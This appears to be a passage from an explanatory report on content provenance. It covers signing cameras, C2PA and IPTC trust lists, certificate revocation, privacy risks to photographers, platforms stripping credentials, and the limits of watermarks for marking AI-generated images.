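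Reference Image works only on the main camera of two expensive phones, and the photographer has to select it before taking the picture. According to InfoQ, developers have objected that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Apple promises that outsiders can't tell whether two reference images came from the same phone, and that it can revoke fraudulent images without exposing the photographer. Outside researchers have had less than three months to test these claims.

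### The sensor faced a real scene

Even a perfect signing camera will sign a photograph of a screen. A forger could generate a picture of the minister announcing the hospital closure, display it on a good monitor in a dark room and photograph it. The photograph would pass every check, because the key would be safe and the sensor would have recorded exactly the light that reached it.

Apple's design doesn't change this, because the company guarantees "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor", and a photo of a monitor fits that description. The developers in InfoQ's report also raised this problem. In August, when Apple's system was still a rumour, Buchanan predicted that Apple's control over both hardware and software would make pictures of screens the easiest remaining attack. Google acknowledges the same risk in YouTube's help pages and says that camera manufacturers will continue to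 develop ways to detect it.

When someone carelessly photographs an image on a screen, the copy shows reflections, the edge of the screen or moiré, a wavy pattern that appears when the screen's pixel grid interferes with the sensor's. Software can look for these signs, but a careful forger can avoid most of them.

Depth is a better test because a screen is flat. Two lenses side by side see an object in slightly different positions, and the shift between the two views, in pixels, is

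shift = f × b / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the distance between the lenses and Z is the distance to the object. Suppose f is 3,000 pixels and b is 1 cm:

| Scene | Nearer object | Shift | Farther object | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister in parliament | Minister, 5 m | 6 pixels | Wall, 8 m | 3.75 pixels |
| The minister on a monitor 0.5 m away | Minister | 60 pixels | Wall | 60 pixels |
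| A fire across a valley | Building, 200 m | 0.15 pixels | Hillside, 400 m | 0.075 pixels |

In parliament the minister is clearly in front of the wall, whereas on the monitor both lie in the same plane. The test is much less useful for the fire, because the difference in distance between the building and the hillside is too small to measure reliably, so the scene looks flat. The camera can still tell that the building is more than half a metre away, but a forger with suitable optics can make a nearby screen appear distant.

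Sony's cameras already record depth information with the signature for this purpose. Other devices would need extra hardware or several frames from slightly different positions. Laser sensors like the one in recent iPhone Pro models measure distance directly, but only up to about five metres. Depth maps make files larger and can reveal the shape of a face or the layout of a room, which a photographer protecting a source may not want to share. The test also gives false alarms when the subject is flat, such as a leaked document, a mural or a television in a shop window. The device also has to sign the depth data as securely as the picture, because otherwise someone with full control of the phone's software, as in Buchanan's demonstration, could supply a false depth map along with the false picture.

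Depth data is useless against a staged scene. The forger could hire an actor who looks like the minister, build a copy of the lectern and film the announcement, and everything in the frame would be physically present. Photographers have long staged scenes for less harmful reasons. Robert Doisneau asked the couple in *Kiss by the Hôtel de Ville* (1950) to pose, though the picture looks like a chance moment in a Paris street. A signing camera would have correctly certified it, because the couple did kiss there.

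Staging therefore undermines the argument's conclusion. The sensor faced a real scene, and the file shows something that happened, but it was a performance. Even if every premise is true, signed capture establishes only that a certain pattern of light reached a certain kind of sensor, perhaps within a known period. Other evidence, such as a second recording or a witness, has to connect that light to the event in the caption.

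Signing at capture still makes some deceptions harder. A person with an image generator can produce a thousand versions of the minister's announcement overnight, while staging one requires a set and an actor, who may reveal the deception. Photographing screens falls in between because it requires little skill but takes time for each picture, at least until someone automates it.

### Devices on the market

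Signed capture had reached several major manufacturers by December 2026, though mostly on expensive models:

| Maker | Devices | Start | Passed C2PA's conformance program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leica | Six cameras, from the M11-P to the SL3-P | October 2023 | No |
| Sony | Eleven models, including the α1, the α9 III and the PXW-Z300 camcorder | March 2024 | No |
| Canon | EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II | July 2025 | No |
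| Nikon | Z6III; service suspended | August 2025 | No |
| Google | Pixel 8 and later | September 2025 | Yes, the Pixel Camera app |
| Vivo | X300 and X500 phones | October 2025 | Yes, the camera app |
| Samsung | Galaxy S23 and later, for AI edits only | January 2025 | No |
| Apple | iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max | September 2026 | No; the phones use Apple's own system |

Samsung's support doesn't really count as signed capture. Succinct's *FAQs*, from the developer of a competing camera app, calls it less useful than Google's because it doesn't cover ordinary photos.

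The conformance program certifies products against the C2PA specification, and no dedicated still camera has passed it. A photo from a Leica or Canon camera can have a valid signature that a conforming platform doesn't trust. Two independent camera apps, ProofMode Capture and VWFNDR, have passed, and so has Google's Pixel Recorder, which signs sound recordings on the Pixel 10. Ring, which makes home security cameras, also has a conforming product.

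Passing certification is not strong evidence that a product can resist attack. Buchanan forged the Pixel Camera app's signatures even though the app had the top security rating. Golaszewski and colleagues say that certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products, and that nobody examines the source code.

ProofMode has the longest history of these apps, and its origins explain why some human rights groups want signed capture despite its flaws. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that his organisation, WITNESS, and the Guardian Project began building such tools about fifteen years ago. People were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake, and the two groups wanted to give witnesses a way to answer. They spoke to Apple around 2016 and 2017 but, in Gregory's words, "were too early".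 These users want to defend genuine recordings, and a signature can help even if a skilled forger could also produce one. Anyone who denies signed footage must at least claim that somebody compromised a phone or staged the scene.

California will require makers of capture devices to offer provenance records on new models from 2028. Smaller companies are also entering the market. *Caim 1 camera aims to prove footage is genuine* (Templado, 2026) describes a camera in development for photographers and filmmakers that has a built-in security chip.

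## Who vouches for the signer

Anyone can make a certificate with "Parliament Press Office" on it, so a valid signature on a clip of the minister means little unless the certificate comes from a recognised issuer. In *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, Goedecke describes opening a forged picture by Neal Krawetz, one of Golaszewski's co-authors, in a checking tool that recognised the signature but flagged the issuer as untrusted. Goedecke thinks Krawetz's warning was right when he gave it, because C2PA's official list of trusted issuers only launched in mid-2025.

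### From the certificate to the trust list

Suppose the photographer's camera has signed a picture of the minister. Its certificate contains the camera's public key and the signature of an intermediate authority. The intermediate authority has a certificate too, which a root authority has signed. The validator works its way up:

1. It uses the camera's public key to check the signature on the manifest.
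2. It uses the intermediate authority's public key to check the camera's certificate.
3. It uses the root authority's public key to check the intermediate authority's certificate.
4. It looks for the root authority on its trust list.

A forger can invent a root authority and build a chain with the same structure that passes every check except the last. Goedecke explains that the intermediate level exists because root keys are valuable. If an intermediate key leaks, the root authority can revoke and replace it, but recovering from a leaked root key would take years, so issuers keep root keys locked away offline.

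C2PA maintains one list of authorities that certify signing products and another of authorities that certify timestamp services, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. Both lists can include intermediate as well as root authorities. Goedecke counted 26 certificates on the main list in mid-2026, but there may be fewer authorities because one authority can have several certificates.

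### How C2PA admits products and issuers

The maker of a camera or editing program has to pass C2PA's conformance program before it can get a certificate from a listed authority. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the company signs a legal agreement and documents its product's security, including how the product generates and stores keys and resists misuse. The program's staff then work through any questions with the company. If they accept the product, C2PA adds it to a public list. According to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the issuer SSL.com, the company also receives a letter, which it sends to a listed authority with its public key. The authority checks the company's identity and issues the certificate.

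The program has two assurance levels, which show how confident a viewer can be that a product signs only what its maker intended. The issuer writes the level into the certificate so that validators can read it. The product's design determines the highest level it can get, but an individual device may receive a lower one. Certificate authorities must meet a separate published policy before C2PA will list them.

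All this replaced an "interim trust list" that companies could join by doing little more than emailing in a certificate, according to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up*, an account of an April 2026 industry summit in Toronto. The World Privacy Forum found that nobody had published the criteria for that list or the names of the people who applied them. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* dates the conformance program's soft launch to June 2025. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Companies can still use certificates from the list until they expire, and C2PA says that anything signed with them before then will always count as valid under the old rules.

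Validators may consult both lists during the transition, as long as they distinguish between them. In February 2026, C2PA's own Verify tool still used the interim list. So if a camera maker's certificate is only on the interim list, one tool may show the maker's photos as coming from a known signer while another doesn't.

The new program has stricter written rules, but in its initial phase companies largely vouch for their own products. This is because auditing is complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), notes on a presentation by Scott Perry. Golaszewski and colleagues, who examined version 0.1 of the program, say that it certifies products without technical review or defined requirements. The claim about requirements seems too sweeping for products that sign, since C2PA now publishes security requirements for them. It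 is fairer for validators, for which they found no security requirements.

### A separate list for news publishers

Even a trusted C2PA signature identifies only a product, but someone who sees the minister's clip will usually want to know which organisation published it. To meet that need, IPTC launched its Verified News Publishers List in September 2024 with the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the German broadcaster WDR (IPTC, 2024). By November 2026, it had added Deutsche Welle, Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, the Norwegian agency NTB and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

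A publisher needs approval from both IPTC and a certificate authority. IPTC first verifies the publisher's identity. Members of IPTC or the European Broadcasting Union only have to send a form from an email address already known to belong to a member. Other publishers must also send documents showing that the person applying works for them and either belongs to their top-level governing body or has its authorisation. IPTC then issues a credential that lasts a year. Separately, the certificate authority checks that the organisation is registered and that the person requesting the certificate may act for it. The usual authorities are DigiCert, D-Trust, GlobalSign, SSL.com and Trufo.

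IPTC's policy, as updated in November 2026, also requires that a publisher's certificate be used to sign only that publisher's material. Some software vendors use one certificate to sign for several newsrooms. Listing such a certificate would make all of the vendor's customers verified publishers.

These checks don't assess the quality of the journalism. IPTC's *Media Provenance* states that the organisation makes no claims about the truth of what publishers produce. The BBC's misleadingly edited Haiti video would have passed. There is a good case for this restraint, because a body that graded journalism would be deciding which outlets the public should believe, and governments would have strong reason to pressure it. A partisan outlet can in principle join, but viewers still benefit because an impostor can't sign as that outlet without stealing its key.

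Not every genuine publisher can join yet. Under its credential policy, IPTC is admitting publishers in phases, taking into account how easily it can confirm an applicant's identity and whether the list already covers the applicant's market. A publisher's absence from the list is therefore not evidence against it.

| | C2PA trust list | IPTC list |
|---|---|---|
| What is on it | Certificates of issuing authorities | Certificates of individual publishers |
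| What a match identifies | A product that passed the conformance program | A news organisation |
| Main evidence behind it | The maker's account of its product's security | Proof of the publisher's legal identity |
| What it leaves open | Who used the product | Whether the publisher's reporting is accurate |

One file can carry both kinds of assurance. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which began work in 2024, has designed an identity assertion with its own signature. The editing program signs the manifest, and the publisher signs the identity assertion to take responsibility for the content. According to Kaptur, a draft statement at the Toronto summit for the music, entertainment, advertising and news industries described C2PA as insufficient on its own and included a request for CAWG support in every tool that creates, modifies or distributes creative work.

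### Withdrawing trust

If somebody steals a signing key, the issuer can revoke the certificate. This protects viewers only if their validators find out about it.

IPTC leaves validators to check whether a certificate on its list has been revoked. It removes a publisher's certificate only in exceptional circumstances, such as when it added the certificate by mistake. Expired certificates stay on the list so that people can still check old material, and revoked ones may stay too. IPTC warns validators not to trust a certificate just because it is listed, and its outline of the validation process includes a revocation check. But C2PA makes that check optional, as Golaszewski and colleagues point out. A validator can therefore follow the C2PA specification and still approve a forgery signed with a stolen certificate that is on the IPTC list.

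C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy. The only method it permits is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which a program queries the issuer about a single certificate. If a viewer's validator does this, the issuer learns that someone at a particular internet address is viewing a file signed with that certificate. Pixel 10 photos each have their own certificate, so the request would even reveal which photo. C2PA instead lets the signer get the issuer's response at the time of signing and store it in the manifest. Encypher's validation library, for instance, reads these stored responses and never contacts an issuer.

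A thief can simply leave the answer out. Suppose someone steals a broadcaster's key on 1 March and the issuer revokes the certificate on 10 March. All the files below have trusted timestamps but no stored answers:

| File | Timestamp | Validator that ignores revocation | Validator that compares the timestamp with the revocation date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine report | 20 February | Accepts | Accepts |
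| First forgery | 5 March | Accepts | Accepts |
| Second forgery | 20 March | Accepts | Rejects |

Checking for revocation stops the second forgery. To stop the first as well, the issuer would have to backdate the revocation to 1 March, which is possible only if someone knows when the theft happened. Without a timestamp, the genuine report would look no different from the forgeries, and a cautious validator would have to reject it.

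Golaszewski and colleagues want to make the check compulsory and propose using certificate revocation lists, which C2PA forbids. The issuer publishes a list of the certificates it has revoked, and the validator downloads the list and searches it on the viewer's own device. The issuer learns that somebody downloaded the list, but not which certificate they were checking. Such lists can grow long, and a downloaded copy may be slightly out of date. Those drawbacks are small compared with not checking at all, and C2PA's privacy concern is a better argument against OCSP than against checking for revocation.

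More than six months after Nikon revoked the certificate that its camera had used to sign an AI image, Golaszewski and colleagues found that two conforming validators still gave conflicting results for the file. Adobe Inspect reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither showed the information a viewer most needed, that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

Golaszewski and colleagues ask that validators give the same answer only when they use the same trust list and the same version of the standard. A viewer who gets two opposite answers can't easily tell whether a different trust list or version explains them.

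### Genuine files that stop validating

Certificates also expire, and genuine material can then fail validation. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot program run by the Arizona Secretary of State. It validated in January 2025 but failed in two widely used tools a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They contrast this with American retention rules, which require election records to be kept for 22 months, some financial records for 25 months and political advertising for two years.

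The image wasn't an election record, and one failure doesn't show how common the problem is. Truepic's *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day* describes the pilot as signing official photos and videos for the public. It also told voters that valid credentials on the office's media would assure them the content was authentic. A voter who had learned to look for those credentials would now have reason to doubt a genuine picture.

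C2PA offers an optional trusted timestamp so that a signature can remain valid after its certificate expires. An archive that needs this should require timestamps and also keep a record of its own successful signature checks.

### Tracing the person behind the camera

C2PA removed people from its core standard partly to avoid exposing creators who are at risk. The World Privacy Forum describes how identity came back through CAWG, whose specification lets an intermediary verify somebody's driving licence, professional membership or social media accounts and attach the results to a particular file. An illustrator who wants credit for her work may welcome this, but it is dangerous for somebody documenting abuses by the police, and the intermediary may hold records that a government can demand.

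The human rights group WITNESS explores such dangers through seven scenarios in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which around thirty experts reviewed, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026). Masnick (2026) quotes one of the scenarios at length in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*. In it, a documentary filmmaker installs production software and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the program attaches these details to everything she exports. Months later she films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, unaware that her name is in the file. The story is invented, but it requires no hacking or technical fault, and the signature would help to prove that the name was correct.

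Leaving out a photographer's name isn't always enough to protect them, because a government could map their movements from the locations, times and device identifiers in months of published photos, even though each detail may be harmless alone. WITNESS also warns that a state could make journalists register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials, without any change to the C2PA specification. In its own assessment of possible harms, quoted by the World Privacy Forum, C2PA acknowledges that governments could use certificates to suppress speech or persecute journalists.

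C2PA's main safeguards are consent and redaction. Its guidance for designers requires products to disclose what they collect and to get the creator's clear consent first. But the wording of the specification has weakened. C2PA said in an earlier version that creators and publishers "always have control" over whether a file includes provenance data, but in the current *Content Credentials* specification it only "strongly" encourages companies to provide that control. The World Privacy Forum says that C2PA can't enforce proper use of the standard, although the conformance program would be an obvious place to make consent a condition.

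Redaction would have helped the filmmaker only if she had known there was something to redact. It also leaves a notice that can reveal what type of information is missing, and C2PA admits that redacted information may sometimes remain accessible. Redaction applies only to assertions, so it can't remove the certificate. A photographer who signs every picture with the same personal certificate can therefore still be traced from one picture to the next. Using a new certificate for each picture, as the Pixel 10 does, removes that particular link.

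Vouching for a signer is harder for a news agency when the signer needs to stay anonymous. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, imagines a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to show that she works for an agency such as Reuters without revealing her name. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify her either, because a court could then force it to do so. Paquin's solutions range from pseudonyms to full anonymity, but greater anonymity makes it harder to revoke a stolen key, because an agency that can't tell its photographers' signatures apart will struggle to cancel the right one.

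Goedecke is less worried about whistleblowers. He expects them to strip ordinary metadata already, and removing Content Credentials is just as easy. He also thinks a signature can help them rebut the accusation that their evidence is AI-generated. His view is reasonable for people who know what their files contain, but WITNESS's filmmaker had never opened the relevant settings.

### The penalty on unsigned work

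People who strip credentials from their pictures for safety may find that others trust the pictures less. C2PA warns against judging a file by whether it has credentials, but the World Privacy Forum finds that C2PA's design treats a gap in the record as a sign of possible untrusted changes. One example in C2PA's guidance for designers labels such a gap an "untrusted edit". An electoral researcher who used C2PA on an election observation mission feared that similar warnings would confuse the public. The pictures from that mission had credentials, but the certificates weren't on the accepted list, so viewers would have seen a warning that the origin was unknown.

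Getting onto a list takes money and paperwork. Commercial authorities charge for certificates, and the World Privacy Forum reports that adding C2PA to a publishing system takes considerable engineering work. One camera maker planned to offer C2PA functions only to selected media outlets, which would need a separate licence. IPTC's authorities have to confirm that a publisher is registered in a supported jurisdiction, which could exclude a newsroom in exile or one that its government refuses to register. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* warns that markets could price signed and unsigned work differently, which would disadvantage marginalised communities and smaller media that lack the tools or avoid them for privacy reasons.

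Goedecke's argument for C2PA makes this objection harder to answer. He says the standard will succeed only when almost every camera signs, so that an unsigned photo is rare and suspicious. He reports that the image-analysis site FotoForensics processes 900,000 images a year, of which about 600 are signed, and that nearly all the signed ones are AI-generated. At that rate, anyone who distrusted unsigned pictures would distrust almost every genuine photograph. If signing did become nearly universal, the suspicion would be better founded on average, but the remaining unsigned pictures would include many from people who can't afford to sign or don't dare to. If the system works as Goedecke hopes, signing can't be fully optional, even though C2PA promises that it is.

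## What happens to provenance when a file is copied

Copying a file often removes its credentials. A C2PA manifest is usually stored alongside the picture data, and most ways of copying a picture reproduce only what it looks like. If people come to distrust unsigned pictures, they will therefore also distrust many that were originally signed.

### How copying removes a manifest

A screenshot of the minister's photo is a new file made from the pixels on the display, so it doesn't include the original's manifest. Exporting the photo from a program that ignores C2PA can also remove the manifest.

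Social media platforms usually decode each uploaded picture, shrink it for phone screens, compress it and write a new file, often without the old metadata. C2PA acknowledges in its guidance for implementers that platforms that don't support its standard routinely remove or corrupt manifests.

If a platform compresses a picture, copying the old manifest into the new file would not be enough to preserve its provenance, because the manifest's hard binding would not match the compressed picture. The platform would have to sign a new manifest, as an editing program does.

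A missing manifest does not prove that a picture is genuine or AI-generated. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 genuine photos and 1,000 AI-generated pictures, 10 of the photos and 600 of the AI pictures have signed manifests. If a platform strips every manifest, all 2,000 arrive without one, so its absence doesn't help tell them apart. If the platform keeps them, 990 genuine photos and 400 AI pictures lack a manifest, so a picture without one is more likely to be genuine. That would still be a poor reason to trust it, because anyone who wants to deceive can delete a manifest in seconds.

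### Audits of the platforms

In October 2025, reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight major platforms with the default settings. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), none of the eight kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube gave any notice that the video wasn't real, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open. Google, which owns YouTube, sits on C2PA's steering committee, as do Meta and Microsoft. A test with one clip can't show how often a platform labels AI video, but it does show that the platforms' ordinary upload systems were discarding the credentials.

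The same month, the publication Indicator reported a larger test of 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and the results were again uneven.

Some of the failures occurred because companies label synthetic images in different ways. Meta AI uses a field in ordinary metadata, while OpenAI and Google put the same information in a C2PA manifest. IPTC, which defined the field, notes that Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, and concludes that those three weren't reading the field.

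Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested a wider range of generators. On 21 September 2026 they asked ten AI tools for photorealistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. This produced 17 files, because some tools could make either pictures or videos, not both. They examined each file for metadata, Content Credentials and watermarks, then posted the files publicly from empty accounts and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours. They posted all 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos to YouTube, for a total of 59 uploads. The platforms labelled 36 of them (61%).

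| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | Share labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (images) | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |

The platforms may have improved between the two tests, but the generators were different and the September sample was small. On Instagram, one file changes the result by six percentage points. The 61% also slightly understates how well the platforms handled marked files, because two of the 17 files, both from the generator Luma, had only a visible watermark. Without those two files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%.

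Some of the misses are hard to excuse. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it labelled neither of the OpenAI files, both of which had readable credentials. YouTube missed signed videos from Grok and OpenAI. It did label the Luma video, possibly because of an internal detection system it introduced in May.

A platform can also read a manifest, add a label and then discard the manifest. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone. The main exceptions were signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. Only TikTok consistently attached a record of its label to the downloaded file. Someone who saves a labelled video from another platform and sends it to a friend may therefore send it without the label or the manifest.

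These uploads were also an easy test, because nobody had tried to remove the signals. Rijsbosch and colleagues separately collected 10,722 public posts and examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 found by searching for words such as "war" and "police", they identified 43 deepfakes, and only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. The sample is too small to give a rate for whole platforms, and the count leaves out any fakes the researchers failed to recognise. The unlabelled deepfakes could have come from generators that add no signals, or lost their signals in an earlier copy. Either way, a missing label on those platforms was not a reliable sign that a video was real.

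### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA's remedy for stripping is the soft binding, a watermark or fingerprint that leads from a copy back to the manifest. With a watermark, the newspaper that publishes the minister's photo could use it like this:

1. The newspaper's software chooses an identifier, such as 7F3A, and writes it into the picture as an invisible watermark.
2. The software records the identifier and the watermarking method in the manifest, computes the hard binding, signs the manifest and puts a copy of it in an online manifest store.
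3. A platform compresses the photo and drops the manifest.
4. A reader's browser finds the watermark in the platform's copy and reads 7F3A.
5. The browser sends the identifier and the name of the method to the store, which returns the manifest.
6. The browser checks the signature and compares the manifest with the copy, for example by showing the reader the original thumbnail.

The newspaper has to add the watermark before it creates the hard binding, because watermarking changes the picture's bytes. It can also watermark a photo that is already signed, but it must then sign another manifest.

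A fingerprint requires no change to the picture. A database holds a code computed from the original, and the browser computes a code from the copy and searches the database for matches. This also works for pictures without a watermark, as long as somebody has registered them, but a search can return several possible matches.

The soft binding interface that C2PA specifies lets a program query different stores in the same way. The program can send a short code in a web address, a longer one in a separate message, or the whole file. The store returns the identifiers of any matching manifests, and the program can then use an identifier to request a manifest. The program can also check which watermarks and fingerprints the store supports, and C2PA keeps an official list of their names. Sending the whole file is convenient when the program can't read the watermark itself, but it gives the store's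 operator a copy of a picture that the user may want to keep private.

Adobe runs one of these services, and its *CAI Soft binding resolution API* explains how a program reads the identifier from a TrustMark watermark and then looks up the manifest in Adobe's store. C2PA expects news organisations and sellers of watermarking tools to run stores as well. It also describes a private store inside a media company, where older software strips the manifest halfway through production and a later program uses the watermark to restore it. This is probably the easiest case, because the company controls every step and nobody is trying to defeat the system.

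On the open web, the reader's software also has to know which store to check. C2PA suggests a directory that maps each watermark to the stores holding its manifest. Young and colleagues say that more research is needed on good practice for stores, including whether they should be centralised or decentralised. Stores must also last as long as the pictures do. If the newspaper's store closes, the photo will still contain 7F3A, but the reader's software won't be able to use it to find the manifest.

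Recovery can expose some kinds of theft. If a thief replaces the newspaper's manifest but leaves the watermark alone, a reader can still find the original manifest and notice the conflict. But the thief could instead replace the watermark too and register a manifest for the new one. The lookup would then work as designed and return the thief's manifest. C2PA answers that the reader will see the thief's signature on the recovered manifest, but this helps only if the reader knows who should have signed it.

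### How a watermark is embedded and read

The simple watermark described earlier uses a fixed rule to make some pixels slightly brighter and others slightly darker. Google's SynthID, which marks the output of the company's AI generators, uses two neural networks instead. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a nearly identical one that contains the mark. The decoder estimates whether the mark is present in a picture.

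Engineers train the encoder and decoder networks together. In each round, the encoder marks a picture, and the training program damages it, for instance by cropping or compressing it. The decoder then tries to distinguish the result from unmarked pictures. The program adjusts the networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes and the visible difference between the original and marked picture. Over many rounds, the encoder learns to place the signal where ordinary editing leaves it intact and people don't notice it.

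Reading the mark is a statistical judgment. Imagine a decoder (not SynthID's) that extracts 100 bits from a picture and compares them with a secret pattern. In an unmarked picture, about 50 will match by chance. The engineers have to decide how many matches are enough:

| Matches required | Damaged bits that a marked picture can tolerate | Chance that an unmarked picture passes | Expected false alarms in a billion unmarked pictures |
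|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | About 1 in 25,000 | About 39,000 |
| 80 | 20 | About 1 in 1.8 billion | Fewer than one |

The lower threshold detects more of the badly damaged copies, but it would also wrongly flag tens of thousands of genuine photos on a large platform.

A watermark that carries an identifier is harder to make reliable, because one wrong bit could lead to another picture's manifest. The encoder can add redundant bits so that the decoder can correct errors, but these bits leave less room for the message.

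Google designed SynthID to survive cropping and compression. The September audit gives some support for this, since Google's tool could still read SynthID signals in the downloaded copies, but only four of the files tested had SynthID marks. Two of those four came from OpenAI and Runway, so a mark no longer shows that a file came from one of Google's own generators. A missing mark is little evidence that a file isn't synthetic, because many generators don't use SynthID.

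### Removing and forging watermarks

Visible watermarks offer the least protection. The Washington Post found that services for removing Sora's logo appeared online in the same month OpenAI released the app.

Invisible watermarks can withstand ordinary handling but not a skilled attacker. Young and colleagues cite the winning entry in a 2024 competition for removing image watermarks, which achieved near-perfect removal with little loss of quality. They also cite similar results for speech. These methods generally rebuild the picture or sound so that it seems the same to people but no longer contains the watermark. In a 2025 experiment they cite, editing with an AI image model could also remove watermarks designed to survive conventional distortions. Someone who only wants to improve a picture could therefore erase its watermark by accident.

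Forged watermarks may be a more serious problem than missing ones, because they provide false evidence. An attacker who learns how the encoder works could mark a genuine photo as AI-generated. According to Young and colleagues, copying a watermark from one picture to another is difficult with conventional signal processing, but machine learning makes it more feasible. The decoder would then read a valid identifier that belongs to a different picture. As a safeguard, C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint in the manifest and comparing it with the copy. This would detect a watermark copied to an unrelated picture, but might miss one copied to an edited version of the same photo.

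A public decoder makes attacks easier because an attacker can change a picture slightly, check whether the decoder still finds the mark, and try again. Young and colleagues recommend that a company add safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or separate keys, before it makes its decoder public. Keeping the decoder private is safer, but then the public can't check pictures for the mark. Google has moved towards openness. SynthID's decoder wasn't publicly available when The Washington Post ran its test in October 2025, but by January The Intercept (2026) reported that Google was telling people to check pictures by asking its Gemini chatbot.

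### An impossibility result

Better engineering might make watermarks harder to remove, but there is a theoretical limit. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues define a watermark as strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without significantly reducing the quality of the output. They prove that strong watermarks for generative AI are impossible if two assumptions hold:

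1. The attacker can tell whether an altered output is still a good response to the original prompt.
2. The attacker can make random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of these changes can lead from any good response to practically any other within a reasonable time.

The attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the quality is still good, undoes it if not, and repeats. After enough rounds, the result hardly depends on the picture the attacker started with. It is then like a randomly chosen good picture that never had a watermark, and a useful decoder must rarely raise a false alarm on such pictures. In symbols, if *f* is the decoder's false-alarm rate and *d* measures how much the result still depends on the starting point, the chance of detection is at most

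*f* + *d*

If *f* is one in a million and the attacker continues until *d* is 1%, the decoder will find the watermark at most 1.0001% of the time. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or access to the decoder, and can use weaker models than the one that made the picture. Zhang and colleagues also used the method to remove several existing text and image watermarks with only minor loss of quality.

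The second assumption is the easiest to doubt, because nobody can easily verify that small changes will lead through the whole range of good photorealistic pictures, or how many rounds this would take. The theorem also does not rule out watermarks that survive compression and casual editing, and such a watermark is all the newspaper needs when a platform strips the newspaper's manifest by default.

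Because the first assumption concerns how well the output fits the prompt, the attack may turn one picture into a different one. That is acceptable to a propagandist who wants any convincing picture of the minister at a lectern, but not to somebody who wants to steal a particular news photo. The theorem is therefore a more direct threat to watermarks that mark AI-generated content than to watermarks that lead back to a published photo, although the removal methods in the previous section can work on both.

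### Microsoft's case for joining signatures and watermarks

Since manifests are easy to lose and watermarks are uncertain, Young and colleagues studied which combinations could still give a high-confidence result. They assumed that a company generates and signs a file in a secure data centre, adds a watermark, and stores the manifest so that it can be found from either the watermark or a fingerprint. They listed 60 combinations of results that a checker could get from the manifest, watermark and fingerprint after attacks and errors.

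Young and colleagues rated 20 of the 60 combinations as high-confidence. In 16 of these, the file still has a manifest that passes every check. In the other four, the embedded manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. This doesn't mean that a third of real files would pass, because the combinations are a logical exercise and not a sample. Young and colleagues expect most files to give no provenance result at all until C2PA is more common.

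For the minister's photo, if the newspaper had prepared it in this way, the ratings would be:

| What happened to the copy | What the checker finds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid manifest in the file | High |
| Somebody deleted the manifest but left the picture data unchanged | Watermark leads to a manifest with a matching hash | High |
| A platform dropped the manifest and compressed the picture | Watermark leads to a manifest, but the hash doesn't match | Low |
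| Compression also destroyed the watermark | Only the fingerprint leads to a manifest, and the hash doesn't match | Lowest |
| Heavy editing destroyed the watermark and changed the fingerprint | Nothing | No provenance claim possible |

The third row shows that a watermark gives a high-confidence result only in limited cases. The hash matches only if the picture data is unchanged, but most platforms compress uploads, and a screenshot creates new data. A watermark can still lead a reader to the right manifest in these cases, but under Microsoft's rules the result is low-confidence. Young and colleagues advise makers of checking tools to consider showing the public only high-confidence results, and to mark any others clearly.

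This rule conflicts with one of the main uses C2PA intends for soft bindings. In one C2PA example, a designer uses AI to create a picture of a monument in a flood, and a malicious user posts a screenshot of it as news. The watermark survives, so a reader's browser recovers the manifest and warns that the picture is AI-generated. Microsoft's method would rate that warning as low-confidence, even though it is correct and useful. The caution makes sense for a claim that a picture is genuine, because somebody could have altered the copy in a way that matters. It does more harm when the warning is that a picture is synthetic, because withholding the result leaves the reader unwarned.

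Fingerprints do worse in Microsoft's analysis. Different pictures can match by accident, and attackers can also make them match or alter a picture so that it no longer matches. A small edit, such as removing the word "not" from a protester's sign, can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. The human review that Young and colleagues recommend adds to the cost, because the database has to keep viewable copies as well as fingerprints. It may also be impossible to switch an existing database to a better fingerprinting method later.

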